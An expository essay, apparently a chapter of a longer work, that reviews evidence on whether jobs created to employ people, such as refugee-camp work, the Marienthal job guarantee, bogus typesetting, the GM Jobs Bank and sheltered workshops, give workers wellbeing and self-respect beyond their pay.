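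In *At least you're likable*, a reply to Imas, Willemyns considers this danger through "Nosedive", a television drama in which people's prospects depend on how others rate them. Willemyns points out that everyone in the drama competes in a single ranking, which need not happen in an economy that values human presence. A gruff carpenter can find customers who like gruff carpenters, but someone who depends on one agency's ratings has less choice.

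Payment does not make attention servile, and it can protect the worker. Gorz observed that a housewife who takes a job in a school canteen has fixed duties and can go home when she has done them, while her duties to her family have no set limit. But he thought volunteers would do caring work best, and wanted everyone to have a paid job of twenty to thirty hours a week and share the care in their free time. This would stop care from becoming the work of a lower class, although patients would still need some people with years of training who were on duty overnight.

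The worker's ability to leave matters most, since attention is valuable partly because the person could have withheld it. A carer who will lose his home if he stops smiling cannot easily withhold his attention, so his client gets less of what she wanted from a human being. A secure income would help them both. If the clerk received his $30,000 whether or not he worked at the hospital, a patient would know that he had chosen to be at the bedside. Workers could also more easily refuse clients who wanted somebody to look down on, so those clients would probably have to pay much more.

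## What do people gain from jobs created to employ them?

Hospitals employ nurses because patients want them there, but governments and charities sometimes create a job because somebody needs one. Elster predicted that such jobs could not give people self-respect. Economists have since tested them with people who had little or no other work, in the Rohingya refugee camps of Bangladesh and in the Austrian municipality that includes Marienthal.

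### A job in a refugee camp

About 780,000 Rohingya, members of a persecuted ethnic group, fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh in late 2017. Bangladeshi law bars them from formal employment. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues recruited 745 refugees aged 18 to 45 from this group who had not worked in the previous two weeks. On average, they spent about eight hours of the waking day on leisure, including napping and sitting idle, and 78 per cent screened positive for depression.

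The researchers picked five people in each of 149 camp blocks and randomly assigned each block to one of three groups for eight weeks. Everyone answered a five-minute survey once a week.

- The control group received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for the survey.
- The cash group received 450 taka a week for the same survey, enough to at least double what a refugee could normally consume.
- The employment group worked three days a week on average for 150 taka a day, which also came to 450 taka a week.

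The workers walked around their block four times a day and tallied what fifteen of their neighbours were doing, such as cooking, praying or sitting at a tea stall. They marked sheets of pictures, so people who could not read could do the job. The work took about two and a half hours a day. Staff checked the sheets for copying and could withhold pay for repeated bad work. At least 98 per cent of the workers finished their sheets every week, and from the third week on few made mistakes.

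This was a created job, because Hussam and colleagues designed the task so they could study employment. But they told the workers that aid organisations wanted to improve their services by learning how refugees spent their time.

The table shows how much better each group did than the control group. The seven measures are in standard deviations, and the index combines them. For comparison, a year of weekly counselling in the same camps reduced mothers' depression by 0.15 standard deviations.

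| Measure | Job | Same money without a job |
|---|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing index | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Less depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Less stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Contact with other people | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Control over one's life | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Feeling of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The overall gain from cash was small enough to be due to chance. Cash raised life satisfaction nearly as much as the job did, but it had almost no effect on depression, and the cash group's self-worth was, if anything, lower than the control group's. Six weeks after the work ended, the former workers still scored 0.16 higher than the control group on a shorter version of the index, and the cash group scored 0.04 higher.

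Since the two groups received the same amount, the difference between them cannot be an effect of income. But everyone knew about all three groups and saw the random number that assigned them to one. Some people in the cash group had probably hoped for the job, and their disappointment may have widened the gap.

### Working for nothing

After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week. They said they could not afford to pay everyone the old wage and asked each worker for the lowest wage they would accept. A random draw then set the wage, so nobody could gain by naming a figure above their true minimum. Those willing to work for nothing then chose between the unpaid week and 200 taka for answering a short survey.

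About 70 per cent of all the workers would do the week unpaid (69 per cent in the paper's introduction). Of those, 77 or 78 per cent still preferred the work to the 200 taka, so about 55 per cent of all the workers gave up money in order to work. The abstract puts the share willing to forgo cash payments to work for free at 66 per cent. The same figure is in the 2021 version by Hussam and colleagues, so it may be left over from an earlier calculation, and 55 per cent is the safest figure to use.

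That is still a lot of people. Two hundred taka was about what the average participant had in savings when the study began, though by this point each worker had earned some 3,600 taka and needed the money less. A few may have hoped the organisation would remember them if more work came up, although the researchers had said it would not. The researchers had also given a random half of the participants a certificate to show future employers, and workers who got one gained no more wellbeing than those who didn't.

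So these refugees valued the work for more than the pay. Supporters of a right to work can cite this result, but so can Desmond, who argues that the benefits of work come from contributing and that a wage adds nothing to them. The result fits his view because people who would do a job for nothing do not seem to need the wage to find it worthwhile.

Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organised a similar activity themselves but had not, which suggests that having an employer who sets the task and expects it done matters. A well-run volunteer scheme could also set tasks and expect them done. To test Desmond's view, the experiment would have needed a fourth group that received the cash and an organised but unpaid job.

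### Why did the job help?

The researchers found little sign that the work helped in the ways Jahoda's account of jobs would predict, by giving people a routine, company and something to do. They gave some workers, chosen at random, a calendar of all their working days and told the others their days a week at a time. The calendar made no difference to how stable people felt. Workers reported spending their days much as the cash group did. Those who had been idlest at the start gained no more than anyone else, and the workers' extra conversations took place mostly on their days off.

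Workers felt about 0.1 standard deviations worse for each day since they had last worked, so being employed without working was not enough.

The best-fitting explanation is that the job changed how people saw their place in the family. The researchers asked participants to rank themselves against the person who brought the greatest value to their family, who counted as a 10. Workers ranked themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than the cash group did, partly because workers moved up and partly because the cash group moved down, though neither change was clear by itself. A similar question about the community gave a slightly smaller and less certain gap, most of which disappeared after controlling for family rank. The researchers concluded that the task's public purpose probably was not the main reason it helped.

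The benefits of a job over cash were also concentrated among men. Men ranked themselves higher in the family with the job and lower with only the cash, while women moved up by about the same amount either way. Hussam and colleagues suggest that men in this conservative community expect to be breadwinners, so a handout may hurt them. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the differences between men and women were not statistically reliable once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

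If the explanation is right, it supports Solow's view that wages let people feel self-reliant. It fits less well with the idea that self-respect comes from being useful to strangers. It also makes the benefit depend on a convention about husbands, and defenders of the post-work view would say such conventions can change.

But the experiment cannot show that purpose is unimportant, because every worker heard the same account of what the tallies were for, and none did the job after learning that no one wanted the results.

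### The job guarantee in Marienthal

In October 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria began offering a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl who had been out of work for nine months or more. The municipality includes Marienthal, where Jahoda and her colleagues had studied unemployment ninety years earlier. The programme ran until March 2024, and Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

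Participants began with about eight weeks of training, which they had to attend or risk losing their benefits. The jobs were voluntary, and everyone offered one after the training accepted it. They earned the minimum wage for their occupation under Austria's collective agreements, about €1,500 a month, compared with an average wage of €3,308 in the municipality.

Some participants took jobs at ordinary firms, where the employment service paid all of their labour costs for three months and two-thirds for the next nine. More worked for a new social enterprise, where they restored furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. Staff matched the jobs to people's health, hours and interests. A 60-year-old man with several degrees, who had made more than 600 job applications in three years, archived the history of Marienthal with the local museum. A former canteen worker does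 office work at a funeral parlour and, since her employer noticed that she could paint, also decorates urns.

Kasy and Lehner sorted the 62 initial participants into 31 pairs matched on age, sex, education, health, past unemployment and other characteristics. One person in each pair, chosen at random, started first, and the other started four months later. The researchers surveyed everyone in February 2021, when the early group had been starting jobs since December and the late group had just begun training.

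The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last column shows how likely a gap this large would be if the programme had no effect.

| Measure | Started first | Still waiting | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | under 1% |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 12% |
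| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17% |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61% |

Psychologists combine the first six measures into an index of Jahoda's benefits of work. Kasy and Lehner conclude that the programme had large positive effects on all five latent benefits. Their randomised results support this fairly well for recognition, less well for activity and only weakly for the other three. Just 43 people answered these questions, so the researchers could easily have missed a real gain.

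The combined index is more convincing, because it rose from 0.57 to 0.68, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Excluding financial strain from the index reduces the average gain from 0.11 to 0.09, so most of the improvement was in the latent, non-financial benefits. The early group had been employed for only about half of the days since October, so if the jobs caused all of the improvement, the effect on someone who was actually working would be about twice as large.

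The early group also reported better general wellbeing but showed no clear change in physical health, anxiety or depression. The sample was too small to rule out a modest improvement in any of them.

People who already had a job rated their status no higher than people still waiting for one, but both groups rated it about 0.1 higher than long-term unemployed people in three similar towns did. Kasy and Lehner take this as a sign that people felt better about their position once they knew a job was coming. That result comes partly from the survey questions, one of which asks how people expect their status to change. Only about a third of the people whom the researchers approached in the other towns completed the survey, and they may not be typical.

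By February 2022, when everyone in the programme had been eligible for a job for at least ten months, the gap with the other towns was 0.13. One of the questions shows a ladder and describes the people at the bottom as having the least respected jobs or no job. Participants who placed themselves higher on it had presumably come to see a guaranteed job as a real one.

### Did the jobs displace others?

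Kasy and Lehner looked for effects on other workers by comparing Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of similar towns whose unemployment had followed the same path for ten years. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to below 1 per cent of the working-age population. Short-term unemployment did not rise, as it might have if the guaranteed jobs had replaced ordinary ones or if people had stopped looking for work until they qualified for the guarantee.

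The programme was small, and the unemployment figures cover a wider postcode area where only about half of the long-term unemployed were eligible. The researchers would probably have noticed if every guaranteed job had left someone else without one, but they could have missed a smaller effect.

Participants spent an average of 771 days in employment over three and a half years, compared with 216 for similar people in the other towns. Subsidised jobs account for 93 per cent of the difference, so the programme mainly gave people work they would not otherwise have had.

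### Was it the work or the money?

The early group in Gramatneusiedl had an average income of €1,280 a month, and those still waiting had €888. No group received the extra money without a job, so the Austrian evaluation, unlike the experiment in the camps, cannot separate the effect of work from the effect of income.

Kasy and Lehner argue that €390 a month is unlikely to explain such large effects, and cite an American study that found no evidence that cash payments improved people's wellbeing. Their later policy brief, *Welfare for the 21st century*, weakens this argument. It describes a German trial in which €1,200 a month for three years improved people's mental health and sense of purpose. The trial shows that money can sometimes increase a sense of purpose, which Jahoda thought people got mainly from employment. But it paid about three times as much, to people from the wider population,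 so it does not show that €390 would have done the same for the long-term unemployed.

The brief suggests that long-term unemployed people may gain more from a job and that most other people would gain more from cash. That seems sensible, but neither trial offered both options to similar people.

The cost estimates have changed since the first version. In June 2025 Kasy and Lehner wrote that the rise in participants' incomes fully matched the programme's cost. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), the version that the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* accepted in February 2026, estimates that the programme cost €237 per participant a month and raised incomes by €102. The policy brief gives about €220 and €153.

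On the accepted figures, sending cash would have raised participants' incomes by the same amount and saved the government €135 a month per person. The government therefore paid roughly €135 a month extra for each participant to have a job rather than only the income. In return, participants got whatever recognition and activity the jobs gave them, and the town got gardens, repairs and help for old people. This looks like good value if the benefits are even half as large as they seem.

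### Can a created job give self-respect?

Elster's prediction does not hold for all created jobs. In the camps, a job created to employ people raised their self-worth more than the same amount of cash did. Kavka and Solow would have expected this. The make-work objection applies only to self-respect, but the camps provided better evidence of gains in self-respect than of gains in routine or company.

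Elster can fairly reply that the refugees thought they were doing something useful, because they believed aid organisations wanted the tallies. If the organisations had no use for the tallies, part of the refugees' gain rested on a false belief, as the insurance clerk's self-respect would if the government hid his subsidy from him.

This reply is weaker against the Austrian results. The participants had been on the unemployment register for months, and the employment service had announced a job guarantee, so they knew why their jobs existed. They still reported more recognition than the people who were waiting. The extra income may explain some of that. But knowing that someone created a job for your sake does not seem to ruin it if the work is plainly useful.

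The policy brief adds that universal guarantees avoid stigma, because a benefit open to everyone doesn't mark anyone as a failure. The Austrian guarantee, however, was open only to people who had gone nine months without work, so taking part showed neighbours that they had been unemployed. Participants still felt more recognised, despite any stigma this caused.

Kasy and Lehner summarise a separate evaluation by two sociologists, Quinz and Flecker, who interviewed participants and concluded that the benefits depended on giving people purposeful work that suited their health and circumstances. Some participants had given up hope of finding an ordinary job and saw the guaranteed one as a source of fulfilment before they retired.

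The make-work objection therefore has to be narrower than Elster made it. It may still apply to people who know that nobody wants what they produce, or that a machine would produce it for much less. The tallies do not test this, because the workers thought somebody needed them. The Austrian jobs do not test it either, because a cheap machine could not have helped the old people or looked after the gardens. The clerk knows about the machine, so the objection may apply to him. On this evidence, his best hope is a new job that suits him and that the town needs, and the evidence does not show that he would gain anything from a subsidy to stay in his old one.

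Both studies are also better evidence about self-respect than about standing, because the refugees ranked themselves in their families and communities, and the Austrians rated their own status and recognition. Neither team asked the families or neighbours how they regarded the participants.

### Public works on a larger scale

Careful researchers designed the tallying job, and social workers looked after the participants in Gramatneusiedl. Large public works programmes cannot give each worker that much attention.

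India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme, which promised rural households up to 100 days of paid manual work a year, is the best-known example. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar (2023) used a randomised experiment to study a reform that improved the scheme. Kasy and Lehner report that the reform had large benefits beyond the scheme and did not crowd out private jobs. Their brief also cites research on public works in Ethiopia that found similar effects on wages and employment.

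One likely reason is that a worker who can always get a public job does not have to accept a worse private one. Kasy and Lehner explain that this also helps people who never take the public job, because employers have to offer them something at least as good. People who dismiss public jobs as make-work overlook how this protects workers' dignity. A farm labourer whose employer insults him can quit on Monday and have paid work mending a road on Tuesday, even if others think the road doesn't need mending.

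The Indian experiment compared places where the scheme ran better with places where it ran worse, so it provides evidence about wages and jobs, not about how the work made people feel. Hussam and colleagues cite an evaluation of a public works programme in Côte d'Ivoire by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues as part of a growing experimental literature that finds psychological benefits from employment, but they note that such experiments were not meant to separate those benefits from the effects of pay.

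Most evaluations of public employment in richer countries have asked whether participants later found ordinary jobs. According to Kasy and Lehner, public employment programmes have generally done badly by that measure. The measure is fair for a training course for 25-year-olds, but it is a poor way to judge a job given to a man of 60 whom employers have turned down hundreds of times, since nobody expected that job to lead to another.

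## What happens when workers know their work is not needed?

The refugees and the Austrians in created jobs had reason to think somebody wanted their work. The make-work objection is most plausible when workers know that nobody will use what they produce. Few employers will pay for such work, but American newspapers did for more than half a century.

### Bogus type

Printers used to assemble newspaper pages from metal type. Around 1900, advertisers began sending newspapers "mats", moulds for casting a whole advertisement without setting type. The International Typographical Union, which represented the printers, saw work disappearing and got publishers to agree that its members would set the type for local advertisements anyway. People in the trade called this "setting bogus". According to Time's *The Bogus Battle*, printers set the type, proofread it, corrected it and put it together for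 printing, then threw it away.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. National Labor Relations Board* (1953) describes the practice in detail. Bogus took up 2 to 5 per cent of printers' time, mostly in slack periods. It cost a newspaper in Rochester just over $5,000 a year and the New York Times about $150,000. The union argued that bogus was the only way to assure jobs for all its members, according to Time's *Manhattan Project*. Some publishers gained too, because a paper that had paid to set an advertisement was happy for its competitors to bear a similar cost.

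The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 forbade unions to make employers pay for services that nobody performed. The publishers argued that setting type that would only be melted down was not a service, but most of the justices disagreed. They held that because the printers actually did the work, unions and employers could bargain over what it was worth. Of the three dissenters, Justice William Douglas called the work "wholly useless", and Justice Tom Clark pointed out that the union would have broken the law if the printers had stayed at home on the same pay, so the law was least effective against the most wasteful practices.

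The ruling let unions demand pay for pointless work but not for doing nothing. Anyone who accepts the make-work objection would prefer the opposite rule. Openly paying for no work would have saved the lead and the proofreaders' time, and nobody would have had to pretend the type had a use.

The printers themselves seem to have guarded the practice. One night at the New York Herald Tribune, thirty of them defied their foreman and left work to check on the backlog of bogus. The paper fired them, and the union got them reinstated later that day. Printers who felt humiliated by bogus would hardly have gone looking for more. But they also had a practical reason to care, because a newspaper with a backlog could not cut its workforce or turn away suitable extra printers, even while nobody was working on the backlog.

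Bogus also took up a small part of the job. A printer who spent nineteen of every twenty hours on pages that people would read could be proud of that work and treat the other hour as a nuisance. So we can learn little from the practice about how a wholly useless job affects someone.

In 1974 the printers of the New York Times and the Daily News gave up their old work rules for a new contract. It guaranteed about 1,800 printers jobs for life and let the papers automate as much as they liked and shrink the workforce as people left (Freeman, 2000, *Working-Class New York*). The printers approved it by 1,009 votes to 41 (Time, *New York Goes Modern*). The Times last used Linotype machines to set an issue on 2 July 1978 (History of Information, *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*).

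The vote suggests that most printers had valued the old rules for the security they provided. But they did not choose freely, because the Daily News had just shown it could produce a paper without the printers. Freeman says automation turned the composing rooms into "ghost towns", but thinks the printers kept both their economic security and their dignity.

Freeman says the same of New York's longshoremen, whose arrangement was more open. From 1964, employers guaranteed at least 1,600 hours' pay a year to men who regularly reported to the hiring halls, whether or not there were ships to unload. A charge on goods passing through the port funded the guarantee. If Freeman is right, workers can keep their dignity while taking money for no work, at least when a union has won it in exchange for accepting machines. But this is a historian's judgement, and Freeman's chapter does not include the men's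 own views of the guarantee.

A job guarantee can also give an employer a reason to make workers miserable enough to quit. The Chicago Sun-Times had promised 96 printers their jobs and wages until at least 2004, and the printers later won an age-discrimination ruling against the paper. CWA's *Chicago Sun-Times Printers Win Age Bias Ruling* quotes the president of their local, who spoke of employers devising "a job so repugnant they would want to quit". The insurance clerk's subsidy would not create this incentive, because with it he costs the firm no more than the machine would.

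### The Jobs Bank

American carmakers made a similar bargain in the mid-1980s. They needed the United Auto Workers union's cooperation to install robots, so they promised to keep displaced workers on the payroll, as the labour specialist Harley Shaiken explained in The Vindicator's *After two decades, jobs bank on notice*. Workers whose jobs disappeared for any reason except falling car sales went into a "jobs bank", where General Motors paid them around 90 per cent of their salary while it looked for other work for them (Milne-Tyte, 2009, *GM ends its jobs bank program*).

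Idled auto workers spent their time in very different ways. Langfitt (2006), in *Idled Auto Workers Tap the Jobs Bank*, met a man who fixed musical instruments at a public school in Lansing, Michigan, and another who earned about $30 an hour on community building projects and had put up a railing at a centre for abused children. Others watched films or did crosswords. *Detroit's Symbol of Dysfunction* describes a worker named Mellon who studied crosswords, watched Civil War films and learned to play Trivial Pursuit in classes provided by General Motors. He also went to an institute that trained casino dealers. A Ford worker in Wayne, Michigan, told a reporter that he hated the monotony of sitting with a crossword all day but that the pay, over $31 an hour, was good.

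The man at the school had the clerk's best option, since he did useful work and kept his wage. The people with the crosswords had something worse than the clerk's cash offer, because they had to turn up to be paid for doing nothing. Researchers could have compared the two groups, but nobody seems to have done so. The surviving remarks come from workers whom reporters chose to interview.

Union officials said that the companies should give these people real work, but the companies had none to offer. In 2005 the carmakers and the parts supplier Delphi were paying about 10,000 workers in this way, at a cost of about $1.3 billion a year, according to the Sun Journal. General Motors closed its jobs bank on 2 February 2009, with 1,600 people still in it. The closure helped meet the conditions of a $17.4 billion federal loan to the carmakers, and the workers went on layoff at about 72 per cent of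 their pay (CBS News' *GM To Cut Controversial "Jobs Bank"*).

Cost and politics ended the Jobs Bank, and there is no sign that shame drove many people out of it. A job with benefits at $26 an hour or more was hard to replace, so we can't conclude that the workers who stayed were content. They do seem to have lost some public respect. Newspapers treated the bank as a joke or a scandal, and it drew a lot of anger when the automakers asked taxpayers for help. Some of that anger was about the money and the union, but the workers were much easier to mock because they did crosswords on paid time.

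### The National Workshops

The National Workshops in Paris are a well-known case of make-work. After the revolution of February 1848, the new government promised work to every citizen. The socialist Louis Blanc had long wanted the state to fund workshops that workers would run themselves, in their own trades. The minister of public works, Alexandre Marie, opposed Blanc's ideas and set up a relief scheme under a similar name. A young engineer, Émile Thomas, organised it along military lines. Thomas later wrote that Marie had expected the scheme to discredit Blanc.

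More than 100,000 men had enrolled by June, and Thomas could not find nearly enough work for them. Jewellers and cabinetmakers levelled earth on the Champ de Mars, a parade ground, for two francs a day, and received about half as much on days without work. Victor Hugo, then a deputy, told the Assembly that the monarchy had had its idlers and the republic would have its loafers.

The workers objected to this description. When another deputy called for the workshops to close, they replied in a public letter that they were willing to work but lacked useful work suited to their trades. They also asked how more than 100,000 people would eat without the pay.

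On 21 June the government ordered the younger men to join the army and prepared to send others to the provinces. Workers put up barricades two days later, and thousands of people died in the fighting before the army crushed the revolt. The constitution of November 1848 did not include a right to work.

These men resented pointless work but were willing to fight for it, because the alternative to digging was hunger or the army. Kavka's point that a created job does more for people than no job fits them well, though the wage may have been what mattered to them. Their letter also supports Elster, since they asked for useful work as well as pay.

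The workshops are poor evidence that a right to work leads to make-work, though opponents of the right have cited them as proof ever since. The man in charge of them hoped to embarrass the idea's best-known advocate. They also grew from nothing to 100,000 workers in under four months, so the government could hardly match each job to the person, as the small Austrian programme did.

### Public jobs in the Gulf

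Oil-rich states can afford to employ people for much longer. In 2001 most Gulf states employed over 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates about 90 per cent, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind. Rulers used these jobs partly to share oil money with citizens, while foreigners did much of the work in private firms.

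In Arab countries, public employees report greater happiness and life satisfaction than private ones, which Chan and colleagues attribute to secure jobs, higher pay and lighter workloads. So people can apparently be content in jobs that they owe partly to the state's generosity. This is weaker evidence about make-work, because public employees include teachers, nurses and police officers, whose work is needed. A fair test would compare clerks in overstaffed ministries with teachers on the same salary, but the surveys that Chan and colleagues cite compare public employees with private ones. Perhaps the clerks are happy because of their high pay and short hours, and would be happier still if someone used their work.

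Many young Gulf citizens would rather wait for a public post than take a private job, so much of the region's youth unemployment is voluntary. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private firms, but people expected higher wages than the firms wanted to pay. Few people want to leave a public job because it is so much better than the alternatives. In India, public jobs with modest pay gave farm labourers a way to refuse bad employers. A job guarantee that pays the minimum wage, as Austria's did, would deter people from private work far less than the Gulf's public jobs do.

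People's dependence on the state can also affect how it treats them. Gulf governments that cut subsidies on necessities often met public objections with tighter limits on civic life and more repression. Public jobs did not cause this by themselves, since these states were never democracies, but a man whose salary, pension and housing come from the government has a lot to lose by criticising it. An American printer with a union contract, by contrast, could take his employer to court. Anyone who wants the state to preserve jobs for the sake of dignity should therefore ask whether workers could enforce their claim to those jobs against a government that wanted to be rid of them.

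### Taking toys apart

None of these cases separates the effect of useless work from the effects of pay, security and politics. A small experiment comes closer. In *Man's Search for Meaning* (2008), the economists Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec paid forty male students to build Lego figures called Bionicles. Students earned $2 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each successive one, and they could stop whenever they liked.

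For half of the students, the experimenter lined up the finished figures on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next, then handed back the same pieces. The researchers called this the Sisyphus condition, after the man in Greek myth who had to roll a boulder uphill forever. Justice Clark had made the same comparison about the lead that went from the printers' tables to the melting pot and back.

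Students whose figures stayed on the desk built 10.6 on average, while those who watched theirs being dismantled built 7.2. Pay fell with each figure, so the second group gave up when the next figure still paid roughly 40 per cent more than the amount at which the first group stopped. Ariely later reported that students who liked Lego built more figures if they could see them accumulate, but liking Lego made almost no difference among those whose figures were dismantled. This suggests that a clerk's enjoyment of his skill may not survive when the work is visibly pointless.

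In the paper's other experiment, students at MIT searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter *s*, again for pay that fell with each sheet. Some wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked over each one before filing it. These students completed 9.0 sheets on average. When the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking, students completed 6.8. When the experimenter fed the sheets into a shredder, they completed 6.3, although they could easily have cheated because nobody checked their work.

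The work in these experiments was equally useless for everyone, though people usually cite them as proof that useless work demotivates people. Nobody needed the pairs of letters, and all the students knew that someone would eventually take the figures apart for the next participant. The conditions differed in whether the experimenter treated the work as if it mattered. Having their work ignored discouraged participants nearly as much as having it shredded. The results are therefore at least as much about how a boss behaves as about whether anyone needs the product.

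Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner came closer to varying usefulness in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), which is also the nearest thing to a large replication. They hired about 2,500 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks to mark objects in medical images. They told some that the objects were tumour cells and that the work would help cancer researchers, told others nothing about the purpose, and told the rest that nobody would keep their results. People who knew about the cancer research were more likely to take the job and marked more images. People who expected their results to be thrown away marked as many images as those told nothing about the purpose, but less carefully.

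Pointlessness seems to reduce effort or care, though the second study found a smaller effect than the first might suggest. Both studies involved short tasks for small sums, and neither measured self-respect. A student can stop building toys after seven and lose nothing, but a clerk cannot stop work halfway through the morning. He may mind pointless work more because he has to do it for years, though he may also get used to it.

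### People who call their own jobs useless

Useless work may be much more common than the few official examples suggest. The anthropologist David Graeber argued in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) that modern economies are full of it. He defined a bullshit job as one so pointless, unnecessary or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify it, but has to pretend otherwise. His examples included receptionists hired to make a firm look important and people who fill in forms so that an organisation can claim to be doing something. He blamed managers who gain status from having more subordinates, and thought automation should already have given most people far shorter hours.

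On this view, the clerk's subsidised job would not be unusual. Graeber also thought that the pretence did the damage. He described a history graduate he called Eric, who managed a computer system that hardly anyone at his firm wanted. Eric came in late, drank at lunchtime and took pointless trips at the firm's expense. When he tried to resign, his bosses offered him more money. He became very unhappy and eventually left. Graeber collected such stories from people who answered his appeal for them, so they show that useless jobs can make people miserable but not how often they do.

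For numbers, Graeber relied on a 2015 poll in Britain by YouGov, in which 37 per cent of workers said that their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. Later researchers used larger surveys and mostly found much lower shares:

| Survey | What it asked workers | Share who thought their job useless |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain, 2015 | Whether their job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | 37% |
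| Dur and van Lent, 47 countries, 1989–2015 | Whether their job is useful to society | 8%, and another 17% unsure |
| Soffia, Wood and Burchell, European Union, 2015 | How often they feel they are doing useful work | 4.8% said rarely or never |
| Walo, United States, 2015 | How often they feel their work benefits their community and society | 19% said rarely or never |

Much of the variation probably comes from the wording. "A meaningful contribution to the world" is a high standard that a good plumber might modestly say he doesn't meet, while "useful work" is a lower one because it could mean useful to the boss. The figures in the table suggest that somewhere between one worker in twenty and one in five has serious doubts, which is a lot of people but far fewer than Graeber claimed.

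Robert Dur and Max van Lent's *Socially Useless Jobs* (2019) found that most of the 100,000 workers in its data cared about having a useful job, and that those who thought theirs was useless were less satisfied with it. It found no upward trend in such jobs over a quarter of a century, although Graeber thought they were multiplying.

### Useless work or bad bosses?

People who call their job useless may be reacting to how they are treated at work. In *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (2022), Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell found that workers who thought their job useless had clearly worse mental wellbeing, as Graeber would expect. But refuse collectors and cleaners, whose work cities plainly need, were more likely than average to doubt that their work was useful. Many of the administrators and professionals whose jobs Graeber considered useless were less likely to doubt it.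 Soffia and colleagues concluded that disrespectful managers, and jobs that give people little say, make workers feel useless whatever they produce.

A cleaner whose supervisor never learns her name might well tell a survey that her work is useless, when the work is useful and the problem is how her supervisor treats her. If most people who say their jobs are useless are in her position, the surveys are poor evidence that pointless work harms people.

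Simon Walo's *'Bullshit' After All?* (2023) shows that bad working conditions cannot fully explain why people think their jobs are socially useless. It used an American survey of 1,811 people, with unusually detailed questions about working conditions, to compare people whose conditions were similar. Those in finance and sales were still more than twice as likely as others to think their jobs socially useless. Managers and office assistants were also more likely to think so, by a smaller margin. Bad conditions mattered too. So some people seem to be reporting a fact about what they do, and others how their employer treats them.

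Neither survey followed the same people from one job to another. Depression can make any job seem pointless, and a bullying manager can cause both the depression and the sense of uselessness. Cases of people with pointless jobs and decent employers would help separate these causes. Eric's bosses liked him and offered him raises, but he was wretched. The Ford worker with the crossword had good pay and a strong union, and he was bored but stayed. Contented civil servants in the Gulf may be another example, if their jobs are in fact unnecessary. These few cases suggest that uselessness can distress people even without a bad boss, but that many put up with it for good pay and security.

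The clerk could truthfully say in any of these surveys that his work is useful. Gans's model instead concerns whether a machine could do the job for less, which none of the surveys covered.

How the firm would use the clerk therefore matters a good deal. If the subsidy keeps him processing claims instead of the machine, he is like a printer who sets by hand an advertisement that readers will see, although a mould would have been cheaper. If the firm buys the machine, lets it settle the claims and then gives the clerk the same forms to check again, he is setting bogus. He would know this by the end of the first week, when he found an error and learned that the claim had already been paid.

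## What does sheltered employment for disabled people show?

People in sheltered workshops usually lack the good pay and strong unions that the idle car workers and the printers who set bogus type had, but somebody normally wants what the workshops make. The Perkins Institute for the Blind in Massachusetts had a workshop by 1840, according to the National Disability Rights Network's *Segregated & Exploited* (2011). The workshop was meant to give blind people permanent jobs, protected from competition.

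### How a workshop runs

A sheltered workshop is a separate workplace, often belonging to a charity, where disabled people do mostly simple, repetitive work under staff supervision. Germann and Resch's *Fostering Identity-Enhancing Work Experiences for Mentally Ill Individuals in a Sheltered Workshop* (2025) describes a Swiss workshop where some people fill and pack products for large companies and others make pasta and baked goods for supermarkets. American workshops often provide other services too. The US Department of Labor's *Employment of Workers With Disabilities Under Section 14(c)* (2024) gives the example of someone who spends two hours a day on an assembly line and six hours in rehabilitation.

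The main alternative is supported employment, which means an ordinary job at the minimum wage or more, alongside people without disabilities and with help from a job coach.

Sheltered workshops earn revenue by selling goods, and governments provide much of the rest. The National Disability Rights Network found that subsidies made up as much as 46 per cent of workshops' annual revenue. But the workers can also subsidise the providers. The sociologist Ruppel, in *Strengths and Limitations of Emergent Employment Models for People with Mental Illnesses*, found that many American providers use the income from very low-paid work to fund their other services.

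Section 14(c) of the Fair Labor Standards Act, the 1938 law that set the American minimum wage, lets employers with a certificate from the Department of Labor pay disabled workers less than the minimum. In 2021, about 90 per cent of the workers on these wages had intellectual or developmental disabilities. According to Yin, Seo and Vu's *The labor market effects of subminimum wage elimination*, an employer sets the wage by finding out what experienced workers without disabilities earn locally for the same job, measuring how much they produce, and then timing the disabled worker.

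Suppose local packers earn $16 an hour and fill 40 boxes an hour. A woman in a workshop fills 10 in the same time, equally well. She is a quarter as productive, so the employer may pay her $4 an hour, although the federal minimum is $7.25. If she reaches 20 boxes an hour, her wage rises to $8. At either speed, the employer pays 40 cents a box, the same as a firm that hires local packers.

Nearly half of the workers on certificates earned less than $3.50 an hour, according to Yin and colleagues. About 10 per cent earned $1 or less.

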